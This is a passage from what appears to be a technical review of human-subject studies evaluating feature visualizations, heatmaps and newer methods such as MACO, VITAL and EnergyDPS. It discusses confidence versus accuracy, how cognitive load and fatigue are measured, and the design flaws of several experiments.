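Features that respond in a small area were easier to understand. Across the six networks, heatmap concentration correlated at 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with plausibility. Random clicks score lower on concentrated features, so the flaw in the baseline doesn't explain this. In the earlier clicking study, too, a version of DINOv2 trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike scored 86.8, compared with 71.2 for the original, and its features were more localized but visually less rich. A higher score may therefore reflect simpler features rather than better explanations.

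### Feeling sure and being right

DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but did badly on the other measures. However, it trailed DINOv3 in plausibility by only 0.001, and SigLIP came last on clicking with the other heatmap method. Different people did the confidence ratings and the clicking, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone felt sure and then clicked the wrong place.

Confidence varied little between the networks, even though their clicking scores differed by up to 15 points. The order of the six networks by confidence was almost unrelated to their order by clicking score (a rank correlation of 0.09, calculated from the table). Someone who relied on how clear the features seemed would have had little reason to avoid DINOv2, and Colin and colleagues note that researchers have treated it as a reference for interpretable features.

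A possible reason is that people base their confidence on how easily a description comes to mind. If all nine photographs show turtles, "turtle" is an easy answer, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. The feature could be responding to the shell, the mud or the whole scene, but which one becomes apparent only when the participant has to pick a place in a new photograph. The study didn't test this explanation, but it found some features that people named confidently but wrongly, and others that they named correctly but with little confidence.

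The earlier finding that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images fits this pattern. For the same reason, the 2021 study by Colin and colleagues measured whether people could predict the network's behavior, not whether they liked or trusted the explanation. Specialists may be just as prone to this mistake. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that the people whose understanding matters are independent evaluators, "not the experts confirming what they already expect", and that researchers have to measure that understanding instead of inferring it.

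### Three displays at once

Participants in both tasks saw the synthetic image alongside natural exemplars and heatmaps, so the study can't isolate what the synthetic image contributed. The instructions described it as one of three hints and warned that it might look "a little bizarre or unnatural". Some participants may have studied it closely while others skipped it, and their scores would look the same.

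Participants in the clicking task probably relied heavily on the heatmaps, which show where a feature responds in nine photographs, to decide where it responds in a tenth. Someone who notices that the bright patch is always on an animal's head can click on the head in the new photograph without looking at the synthetic image. In their 2021 study, Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps fail when people need to know what in a region matters and not just where to look. A synthetic image might supply that information, which would make it more useful for describing a feature than for clicking on where it responds.

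A simple experiment could test whether the synthetic image improves scores. One group would see the photographs and heatmaps, and another would see the same display plus the synthetic image. If the scores were equal, participants could skip the synthetic image to save time.

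## Reported effort, cognitive load and fatigue

Leaving out the synthetic image might save effort as well as time, because some people find such images tiring. After their experiments in 2020, Borowski and colleagues talked with participants about how they had approached the task. A few called the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Four said their first "gut feeling" about these images was more reliable, and three stressed how much the weakly activating images had helped them decide.

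These remarks show that synthetic images can feel like hard work to some people, even in a quiet room with no time limit, but they don't show how common the problem is. The researchers asked the ten experts in the first experiment and the newcomers in the second about their strategy and whether it had changed, so anyone who mentioned exhaustion probably did so unprompted. Others may have felt the same without saying so, and some might have called the photographs exhausting too if asked. Everyone had answered well over a hundred questions by then, so the complaint may have been more about the session than the images.

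Some of that work may come from searching for the right cue. Participants looked for colours, edges, orientations, repeated patterns, small local structures and small objects, and most changed their approach during the experiment. Someone who doesn't know which kind of cue matters for a unit has to try several, and an unfamiliar image probably makes it harder to choose where to start.

If first impressions are more reliable, some of the extra seconds people spend on synthetic images are wasted. But people may misjudge this, because they remember abandoning a correct first guess better than they remember the times a second look helped. A fairer test would give people either a few seconds or unlimited time on the same units, then compare their accuracy to see whether the extra time helped.

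### Ratings of intuitiveness

Before the main questions, each participant saw three units, one from a low, a middle and a high layer. For each unit, participants saw synthetic images and photographs that strongly activated it, and used a slider to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs. All three units came from the overview in *Feature Visualization*, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to give the method the best chance of high ratings.

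The average rating was still about neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. Participants in the second experiment rated the same three units again at the end, after answering 80 main questions with synthetic references and receiving feedback on each. The ratings rose slightly on average, but the increase was significant only for the unit from the middle layer (p < 0.001).

This is weak evidence that people get used to synthetic images. The experiment had no group that rated the units twice without practice in between, so seeing the middle unit a second time may have been enough to raise its rating. Three units are also too few to show what kind of unit benefits. The slider measured satisfaction, not effort. One person might study a set of images for a minute before seeing the connection and then rate it as highly intuitive, while another might glance at the same set and give it a low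 rating.

### Why catch trials and repeated questions don't measure fatigue

Borowski and colleagues mixed catch trials into the main questions so that they could discard blocks in which a participant had stopped paying attention, for example because of fatigue. In a catch trial, one query image was an exact copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, and the researchers kept all the data.

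Someone who guesses still gets half the catch trials right, so the miss rates of 1.1% and 1.8% suggest that people guessed on about 2% and 4% of questions. But fatigue usually has milder effects than random clicking. A tired participant might look at three reference images instead of nine, or settle for the first theme that comes to mind. That would lead to mistakes on difficult units, but the participant would still easily spot an exact copy in a catch trial.

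Catch trials are also a weak check on any one participant's attention. Each participant in the first experiment had 18 of them, and someone who guessed on one question in ten would still have a 40% chance of getting all 18 right. More importantly, a total for the whole session can't show whether performance declined, and 15 misses across both experiments are too few to compare early blocks with late ones.

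At the end of the first experiment, participants answered six of the main questions again for each kind of reference. They mostly gave the same answers when they had synthetic or natural references, but were less consistent when they had none. Accuracy fell slightly with synthetic references, rose slightly with natural ones and rose most with none.

The small drop is weak evidence that synthetic images tired people, because each condition had only 60 repeated answers and one answer changed the score by 1.7 percentage points. Many participants also remembered the questions, and the feedback had already shown them the right answers. Memory would therefore have raised their accuracy, which could have hidden any fatigue.

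Borowski and colleagues also describe the choice of repeated questions inconsistently, once as random and once as the three questions each participant had been most confident about and the three they had been least confident about. If they chose by confidence, the repeated questions weren't typical. Scores on the high-confidence questions had little room to rise, and some correct answers on the low-confidence ones were probably lucky guesses that participants might not repeat.

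### Looking for a decline over time

Fatigue builds up with time on a task, so measuring it requires recording accuracy and speed throughout the session. The order of conditions also has to vary across participants. If everyone saw photographs first, a drop in accuracy with synthetic images could come from the images themselves or from fatigue.

Borowski and colleagues did vary the order, but averaging over the two orders hides any fatigue. To see it, a researcher could fit a model such as

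log-odds of a correct answer = u + bS + ct + dSt

Here u reflects how easy the unit is, S is 1 for synthetic references and 0 for photographs, and t is the number of questions the person has already answered. The coefficient c measures how performance with photographs changes during the session, and d measures how that change differs with synthetic images. A clearly negative d would be evidence that people tire faster with synthetic images. The researcher could analyse response times in the same way. Borowski and colleagues published their data, so a first attempt might not need new participants.

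Practice can hide the effect of fatigue on accuracy. Newcomers in particular said that feedback had helped them learn new strategies. Since learning raises accuracy and fatigue lowers it, steady accuracy could mean that neither happened or that they cancelled out. A break would help to separate them, because people should recover from tiredness but keep most of what they have learned.

If synthetic images tire people, the photographs that follow will also be harder to judge, so an experiment that alternates between them will underestimate the difference between the two. A cleaner design would give one group only synthetic images for an hour and another group only photographs, then test both on the same final questions. Offering a few extra questions for extra pay would show whether people were still willing to continue, which can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

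### How researchers measure load

The NASA-TLX is probably the best-known workload questionnaire. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. The full version also weights the six scales by how much each one matters for the task. The "raw" version simply averages them. Suppose someone gives these ratings after an hour with synthetic images:

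| Scale | Rating (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 70 |
| Physical demand | 5 |
| Time pressure | 20 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 |
| Effort | 65 |
| Frustration | 40 |

The ratings add up to 240, so the raw score is 240/6 = 40. If the same person rated photographs 20 points lower on both mental demand and effort, and the same on the other four scales, the sum would be 200 and the raw score 33. The 20-point difference on the two most relevant scales shrinks to 7 points because the average also includes physical demand and time pressure, which hardly apply to looking at pictures without a time limit.

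The performance scale can also cause mistakes, since a high number means failure. If a researcher recorded this person's performance as 60 out of 100, with high numbers meaning success, and forgot to reverse it, the raw score would be 43 instead of 40.

A single rating of mental effort is quick enough to collect after every unit. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) used a nine-point scale from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". With one rating per unit, a researcher could check whether the units people find demanding are also the ones they get wrong. However, a single rating doesn't separate effort from frustration, and people may rate a question as easy only because they felt sure of their answer, though such confidence is often misplaced.

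Some measures of effort, such as the dual-task test, don't rely on people's opinions. Participants study the images while doing something simple, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they respond to the tone more slowly with synthetic images than with photographs, the synthetic images probably take up more of their attention. The extra task may disturb the viewing, so the test needs a control group without the tone.

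In their 2020 experiments, Borowski and colleagues recorded accuracy and response times, but no workload ratings, dual-task results or pupil sizes. Their darkened room and chin rest would be well suited to measuring pupil size. Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, but they respond much more strongly to light. A dark photograph would widen them regardless of mental effort, so researchers would have to match the brightness of synthetic and natural images.

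### Workload with other kinds of explanation

Studies of other kinds of explanation show what workload ratings can detect and how they can mislead. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. A program recommended settings that weren't quite right. Participants cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone, then three with an explanation of which settings to change. A third saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as text.

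Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without an explanation and 54% with one. Average mental demand on the NASA-TLX fell from 64.8 to 58.6, and average effort from 64.3 to 57.7. The three formats didn't differ significantly in total workload (p = 0.89) or on any single scale.

Chakraborty and colleagues assigned people to formats at random, so the comparison between formats is fair, but it can't rule out moderate differences. With 71 people per format and ratings this varied, the margin of error for a difference in mental demand between two formats is about 9 points. The comparison with no explanation is weaker because the explanation always came second. By then, people had practised on three eggs, which might also have made the task feel easier.

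The total score didn't change significantly when people received an explanation, even though several of its parts did. The performance scale may explain this. Average performance ratings rose from 37.4 to 54.4, where higher is better. If these ratings were averaged into the total as they are, the improvement would almost cancel the falls in mental demand, effort and frustration, and the total would drop by less than 1 point (assuming that physical demand and time pressure stayed the same). If the scale were reversed first, the total would drop by about 6 points. The separate scales are therefore easier to interpret than the total.

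Medical studies have tested explanations that add information instead of presenting the same information differently. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images. The clinicians diagnosed ten images alone, then ten at each of four stages with an AI system. The system suggested a diagnosis in the first stage, added probabilities in the second, marked where a tumour might be in the third, and showed its confidence level for different parts of the marked area in the fourth. After each stage, the clinicians rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales from the NASA-TLX.

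Mental demand barely changed. It was 0.04 to 0.18 points lower at the later stages than at the stage that showed only a diagnosis, and none of these differences was significant. Stress was 0.39 points higher when the system marked the tumour's location (p = 0.015). It was 0.21 points higher at the stages before and after, which was not significant.

All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so the ratings mix the effect of the explanation with that of time on the task. Growing fatigue alone doesn't explain the pattern well, since stress was lower again at the last stage. The one significant result is only just significant after a common correction for testing three stages, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. It is no longer significant if the correction also counts the tests of mental demand, which lowers the threshold to 0.008. Twenty-eight people are too few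 to conclude that the added information had no effect on mental demand.

Cognitive load can depend on the kind of explanation. As evidence, Rezaeian and colleagues cite *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023), which measured load and performance in 271 prospective physicians. The study used chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) is the closest of these studies to feature visualization. Its 90 participants looked at saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing the areas of an image that were important to a network's prediction. One group saw the maps as continuous colours, another as contour lines, and a third as masks that only separated important areas from unimportant ones. In each of 60 questions, participants saw nine versions of the same map and selected all those that captured the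 object in the photograph. The study took about an hour and ended with the NASA-TLX.

People who saw contours rated the mental effort at 5.6 on average, compared with 4.97 for those who saw heatmaps. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many versions they selected. This suggests that one way of drawing the same information can take more effort than another without changing people's judgements, a difference that accuracy scores alone would miss. But the evidence is weak. Each average has a margin of ±0.47, and even if these are 95% margins, the margin for the difference would be about 0.66, slightly more than the difference itself. People also answered the questionnaire only once, at the end, so their ratings can't separate the load of a single question from the fatigue of answering sixty.

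### COGAM's trade between load and accuracy

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to account for cognitive load when designing an explanation. They explained predictions of house prices based on twelve facts about a house and its neighbourhood. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up the effects of these facts on the price and shows each effect as a curve. The GAM is accurate, but the reader has to interpret twelve line graphs. A sparse linear model shows a single bar for each important fact, which is simpler but less accurate. COGAM keeps the most informative curves, smooths them, turns other curves into bars and drops the facts that matter least.

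To decide how much to simplify, Abdul and colleagues needed a number for load. They counted the stretches of each curve between its turning points, so that a curve with three turning points counts as four sections. Then they had 305 people study 27 versions of the display and measured how long each person took. The times fitted

log(reading time) = 0.039C + 0.071L + 0.048B + other terms

where C is the number of curve sections, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars. The other terms include the reader's age and how accurately they remembered the display. A curve with three turning points adds 4 × 0.039 = 0.156, about as much as three bars (0.144). So one fairly complicated curve takes about as long to read as three simple bars, and may well be more informative.

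Abdul and colleagues' formula explained 34% of the variation in log reading time. In the study by Kruschel and colleagues, the number of peaks and dips in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in rated effort. These results are closer than they look because Kruschel and colleagues predicted the average of at least twelve people's ratings for each chart, which removes most of the differences between people, rather than a value for each person, as Abdul and colleagues did. Kruschel and colleagues also removed the labels from the charts, so their participants were rating shapes more than explanations.

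Of the 1,858 people who started the main COGAM experiment, 398 passed a chart-reading test. Each of those 398 saw only bars, only curves or the COGAM mixture. They studied the display for as long as they wanted, knowing it would disappear, and then redrew parts of it from memory. Later they saw it again and answered questions about how the predicted price would change if one fact changed.

People read the COGAM display about as quickly as the bars and remembered it about as well. The full set of curves took longer to read, and people remembered it less well. But people with the curves answered the questions about price changes most accurately, followed by those with the COGAM display and then the bars. Self-reported load averaged 5.77 out of 7 and didn't differ significantly between the displays. Abdul and colleagues suggest that memorizing any of the displays was demanding, and that people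 who saw only one had nothing to compare it with.

Someone comparing the displays by load ratings alone would have found no difference between them, and someone using only reading time would have rejected the curves, although they were the most useful for the questions about price changes. COGAM was a reasonable compromise here, but Abdul and colleagues had deliberately chosen a version that they expected to be nearly as accurate as the curves and nearly as easy to read as the bars. In their simulations, some other datasets allowed no such compromise, and more accurate displays were also more demanding.

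### What carries over to feature visualization

The lessons about method carry over best. People should rate synthetic images and photographs for comparable units within the same study, because a rating without a comparison may show only that the whole task is hard. They should give their ratings after short blocks presented in a balanced order, and researchers should pay more attention to the separate scales than to their total.

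Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that format doesn't matter probably doesn't apply to the choice between synthetic images and photographs, because they presented the same advice in three ways, while the two kinds of image contain different information about a unit. Their result would be more relevant to smaller choices, such as how to arrange the same nine images on the screen, though the saliency-map study suggests that effort may differ even then.

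Load may also grow with the number of things a viewer has to keep track of, as it did with charts, but that number is probably not the number of images. A viewer who recognizes nine photographs of turtles at once might treat them as a single item, but might have to keep track of nine synthetic images separately if they have no familiar object in common. If so, synthetic images would impose a higher load than the same number of photographs. Researchers could test this by removing the reference images after a while and asking people to describe them, much as Abdul and colleagues asked people to redraw curves. Formulas based on turning points or bars would not help, because a chart has labelled axes and its reader knows what to look for, while someone reading a feature visualization has to discover that first.

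Grouping similar units might reduce the load of studying many of them. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) argues that showing hundreds of a text network's internal states one by one places a heavy cognitive burden on users, so its tool combines similar states into a small diagram. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used the tool identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those who used LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions. Better diagnoses don't prove that the diagram took less effort, but a display that grouped similar image units would be worth testing for both accuracy and effort.

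### When effort is useful

Lower effort is an improvement only if people still learn what they need. *Incremental XAI* (2024) reviews research on the cognitive demands of explanations and concludes that explanations must require neither too much effort nor too little. High cognitive load makes them less effective, but oversimplifying them reduces trust, and some designers deliberately prompt people to think while they read.

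The viewer who first thought a unit detected dogs' heads, and then worked out that it responded to fur, did more work than someone who stopped at the first guess. Hiding the pictures that contradicted that guess would have reduced the viewer's load but left them with the wrong answer. By contrast, trying to make sense of a stray eye that the diversity term had added would be wasted effort.

Researchers sometimes combine effort and results into one efficiency score:

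E = (P − R)/√2

P is performance and R is rated effort, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A display gets a combined score of 0 whether it is one standard deviation below average on both or one above average on both. These two displays would suit different uses, so reporting performance and effort separately is better.

Researchers can find wasted effort by changing the display while keeping the units the same. If people then report less effort but predict the units' responses to less extreme photographs just as well, the effort they saved wasn't helping them make those predictions. A drop in accuracy would mean that at least some of that effort was helping.

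## Newer visualization methods, heatmaps and example images compared

Three newer methods, MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS, were designed to visualize the same unit in pictures that people could read more easily than those from the 2017 recipe. All three draw on real photographs. MACO uses one overall statistic from photographs, VITAL uses the network's responses to a set of them, and EnergyDPS uses an image generator trained on them. In each team's own study, people did better with the new pictures or gave them higher scores, but none of these studies had people do the same task with the photographs themselves.

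### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

You can write any image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that stretch across the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Along one row of pixels, a single wave adds brightness equal to

r · cos(2πfx + φ)

where x is the position, f the frequency, r the magnitude and φ the phase. Raising r makes the stripes stronger, and changing φ slides them sideways. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. If you slide the same waves out of line, the edge falls apart, although the picture still contains just as much fine detail as before.

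The 2017 recipe can change both magnitude and phase. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the pictures it made for a vision transformer had much stronger fine waves than photographs have. They hadn't seen this on older networks such as VGG, and they suspect it is why the recipe's pictures are so noisy on newer networks.

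MACO takes the choice of magnitude away from the optimizer. The program first averages the magnitude of every wave over a large set of photographs, which it has to do only once. It then looks for the phases

φ* = arg max over φ of E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

Here r is the fixed set of magnitudes, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, a is the unit's activation, τ is a random change to the image, and E is the average over such changes. At each of 256 steps, the program adds a little noise, crops the image to about a quarter of its area, and shifts the phases in the direction that raises the activation. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people rely on it much more than on magnitude to recognize objects.

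This leaves no penalty weight to tune, but it forces the same mix of coarse and fine detail on every picture. If a unit responds to clear blue sky, its picture must still contain an ordinary amount of fine detail somewhere. MACO therefore includes an optional transparency mask, which records the areas the optimization pushed hardest and fades out the rest.

Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on people by adapting the question about two covered copies of one photograph. They analysed data from 174 participants, who each answered 57 questions about 19 ImageNet classes in three networks. One group saw pictures from the 2017 recipe, a second saw MACO pictures with the mask, a third saw MACO pictures without it, and a fourth saw no pictures.

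Seeing MACO pictures rather than no pictures raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92 without the mask and by 0.69 with it. The older pictures raised them by about 0.26, which was not significant. If people without pictures were right 60% of the time, as in the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, these gains would take them to about 79% with unmasked MACO, 75% with masked MACO and 66% with the older pictures. There was no significant difference between the two MACO groups, and so no evidence that the mask helped.

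Because one group had no pictures, this is better evidence than most studies of new methods offer. However, the units all came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as peacocks or broccoli. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the MACO picture can choose the copy in which the peacock is visible, so we can't tell from this result whether MACO helps with units in the middle of a network, which often respond to things that have no name.

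A pilot for this study also shows how much participants can work out from the question alone. In the pilot, the program placed the harmless square wherever it raised the activation most, often on the background, and participants without pictures still got 83% right. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

They also dropped 17 of the 191 people they recruited for scoring significantly below chance. Even if everyone had guessed, fewer than ten would be expected to score that low, so some of the 17 were probably following a misleading cue. Removing only low scorers raises the averages and could affect the comparison if one group lost more people than another.

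Colin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they replaced some photographs with MACO pictures, so MACO pictures are probably still less useful than photographs. This evidence is indirect, because they never showed MACO pictures alone.

### VITAL: imitating the response to real images

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, looks for an image that makes the network's inner responses resemble its responses to real images, rather than one that produces a high activation. For a class, it uses 50 randomly chosen photographs of that class as the real images. For an inner unit, it cuts photographs into small patches and uses the 50 that activate the unit most, taking at most one per photograph.

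The program runs these references through the network. For each channel in several layers, it sorts each reference's activations across all positions from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists over the references. It also sorts the activations for the picture it is working on, compares the two lists rank by rank, and changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences.

For example, a channel that responds to dogs' faces might have only four positions. Each photograph shows one face, so the sorted list for the photographs might be 0, 0, 1, 5. If the picture so far contains three faces and gives 0, 3, 4, 5, the mean squared difference is (0 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.5, and the program can lower it by removing the two extra faces. Activation maximization would keep them because they raise the channel's average activation from 1.5 to 3.

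Sorting discards the positions, so the list is the same wherever the face appears. The deeper layers still record some, but not all, of the larger structure. Görgün and colleagues attribute lost local detail and unrealistic structure, as in a flawed image of a Persian cat, to the matching. VITAL also does poorly on complex scenes such as an ambulance.

For inner units, the program also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. It gets the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the response backwards through the network and divides it among the parts that produced it. As a result, the grass around a bird has little effect on the picture for a unit that detects beaks.

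Fifty-eight volunteers took part in the main user study, which had three tasks:

- rating, from 1 to 5, how well pictures of ten classes fitted the class name
- rating, from 1 to 5, how well pictures of ten inner units matched the photograph crops that activate those units most
- naming what they saw in nine class pictures, without being told the class

In both rating tasks, VITAL received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. For the naming task, a language program measured how close each answer was in meaning to the true class. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the 5th percentile, VITAL scored about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for MACO and DeepInversion. DeepInversion is an earlier method that, like VITAL, matches statistics of the network's responses, but it works only for classes.

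The naming result is the most convincing, because participants had nothing on the screen to match the picture to. The matching task is partly circular, because VITAL builds its picture of an inner unit from highly activating photo crops, and participants then judged how well the picture resembled such crops. A high score shows that VITAL achieved the resemblance it aimed for, but the picture could still mislead people about the unit. The task used crops only as the standard of comparison, so it didn't measure how well people would have understood the units from the crops alone.

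Görgün and colleagues also ran a smaller study with 42 people, using questions about covered photographs like those of Fel and colleagues:

| Method | Class units: correct | Inner units: correct | Inner units: confidence (maximum 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |

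The percentages and the design imply 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units, so VITAL beat MACO by only three answers on class units and eight on inner units. The three-answer gap could easily be luck, and the eight-answer gap is borderline. The study also had no group that answered without visualizations. Since people in the MACO pilot got 83% right without them, the photographs in the questions may explain much of the 87% to 95% scores.

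### EnergyDPS: steering an image generator

Zhou and colleagues start from a different idea of what an explanation should be. Activation maximization returns a single extreme image. They would rather draw typical images from the set of natural-looking ones that activate the feature. They write this as

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how likely an image x is as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much activation counts. If two images are equally natural and β is 1, an image with an activation of 4 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 2. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this formula changes the natural distribution least, with change measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

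Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step:

1. The diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will look like.
2. The program runs this estimate through the network under study and reads off the feature's activation.
3. It calculates how to change the noisy image so that the activation would rise.
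4. It removes some noise as usual and adds a small push in that direction.

The program stops trying to increase the activation once it passes a preset cap, which lets the researchers aim for activations like those of the best photographs. In their comparison, the pictures had an average activation of 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO, so neither method had the advantage of a more extreme target.

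Zhou and colleagues also show one feature at several activation levels. At low levels the pictures contain green surfaces and painted lines, like a tennis court, and at high levels they reliably contain a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the highest level would probably call this a ball detector. A series like this could help people predict how a feature responds to less extreme photographs, which they do badly from pictures of the maximum. But it also gives them more pictures to interpret, and one example can't show how often the extra pictures help.

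The human evidence comes from a small pilot in which four people and two AI models rated pictures made by MACO, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer for 100 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3. DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt of an image generator until its pictures activate the feature. Raters saw four pictures at a time without knowing which method had made them. They described what the four had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (very clear).

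| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper's summary gives average human ratings of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these include only the first three of the four raters. With all four, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. Every rater put EnergyDPS first, but the size of its lead depends heavily on one person. Person 3 scored it 2.55 points above MACO, while the other three scored it an average of 0.30 points above.

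The raters' descriptions also varied slightly less for EnergyDPS, which suggests that its images led people to more similar interpretations. But nobody tested these interpretations by having people predict the feature's response to new images. The researchers retrieved the top four photographs for each feature and used them to set the activation level and illustrate the paper, but left them out of the blinded ratings. Including them would have added only one set of four images per feature.

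### What a borrowed image can hide

A picture that borrows more from photographs is usually easier to recognize, but it is harder to tell what the unit contributed to it. Fel and colleagues measured part of this tradeoff on a vision transformer by removing parts of MACO. When they removed the random crops and noise, the class output's response rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real photographs of the class.

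VITAL's class pictures depend unusually heavily on the photographs. For a class in ResNet-50, the program chooses photographs by their label and matches the responses they produce in the layers before the final one. It doesn't use the class unit's weights, so swapping the weights of two classes would leave both pictures unchanged. The picture therefore shows how the rest of the network responds to photographs of the class, which may include features that don't affect the class unit.

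Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance scores to class pictures, which brings the class unit back in. The picture of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, then lost its stem and kept mainly the cap and the colour around it. That is probably closer to what the network uses, but people recognize a whole mushroom more easily. The researchers call this a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness, and left the scores out of their standard class pictures.

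They also deliberately contaminated the reference photographs with 20 images from outside the class. CLIP then recognized the class in 47% of the pictures, down from 67%, but the network under study still assigned 99.9% of them to the right class. Checking the pictures with that network would therefore not have revealed that the references were bad.

EnergyDPS uses the feature's activation to steer every picture, but only towards images that the diffusion model can produce. When Zhou and colleagues swapped in a generator trained only on faces, an automatic measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that even a broad generator favours natural-looking explanations and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. DiffExplainer is even more limited because it relies on prompts, which can't easily describe a texture that has no name. *DEXTER* (2025) searches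 for prompts made of ordinary words. On one feature that Zhou and colleagues tried, its best picture reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

An overly natural picture does little harm when a researcher wants a quick first idea of what a unit responds to. It matters more when the researcher suspects that the network relies on a strange cue, because a method that favours natural images tends to remove such cues.

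### Seconds to make, unknown minutes to read

Görgün and colleagues report these times for making one picture:

| Picture | Time |
| --- | --- |
| MACO | 23 to 28 seconds |
| VITAL, class | about 40 seconds |
| DeepInversion, class | 1 to 3 minutes |
| VITAL, inner unit | 2 to 3 minutes |

The VITAL times include the work on the reference images. Zhou and colleagues' time for MACO, 48 seconds, is about twice as long, but they ran it for 1,000 steps on their own hardware, so the times from the two papers shouldn't be ranked together. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, DiffExplainer took 217 seconds per picture, more than twice as long as EnergyDPS. Even so, generating the four EnergyDPS pictures that a rater saw for one feature would take over six minutes if done one after another.

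Much less is known about how long viewers take to interpret the pictures. Participants in the MACO study needed roughly seven minutes for 63 questions, including practice, or under seven seconds each. That is less time than it takes to make one of the pictures, but recognizing a peacock is one of the easier tasks for a viewer. Neither Görgün and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how long people looked at each picture, so we can't tell whether the extra computing time reduced viewers' effort.

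### Heatmaps and altered photographs

A visualization can also start from a photograph and exaggerate what the unit responds to. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, called the result a "feature attack". Their program took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and changed its pixels over 500 steps to raise the activation, while limiting the total change. They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because the changes were barely visible when they used an ordinary network.

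In one example, it was unclear from six photographs of a monkey which part of the animal a unit responded to. The heatmaps were inconsistent, highlighting the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. The feature attack amplified the limbs and tail, and the researchers concluded that the unit was responding to those.

In the crowd study, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 such displays, each with the most activating photographs, their heatmaps and the feature attacks. Workers described the feature, rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were, and said which view had helped most:

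| Most useful view | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Heatmaps | 43.18% |
| Heatmaps and feature attacks | 32.14% |
| Feature attacks | 17.67% |
| Neither | 7% |

About 75% of the answers credited the heatmaps and about 50% credited the feature attacks. The plain photographs were always on the screen, but the question was about the other two views, so the result doesn't show that heatmaps help more than photographs. A heatmap is also of little use without the photograph under it.

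These are preferences, and nobody tested whether the preferred view led to better predictions. But the study also recorded how easy people found the features, which is closer to measuring effort than most accuracy studies get. Average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint of the scale for more than 800 features. Workers earned 50 cents per task and about $12 an hour, which implies about two and a half minutes per feature. That is a realistic time for looking through a full display and putting the answer into words, and far longer than it takes to click on one of two photographs.

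Singla and colleagues then gave 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft an hour each with a debugging tool built on these displays. The tool finds features whose absence is associated with mistakes. One feature seemed to respond to dog collars. The network was wrong in 32% of its Rhodesian ridgeback predictions when this feature was weak, compared with 21% of all its ridgeback predictions. Ten practitioners could describe the features in both cases they examined. The other four struggled with features that seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how the pictures related to the activation, and they wanted more examples.

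### Finding planted faults

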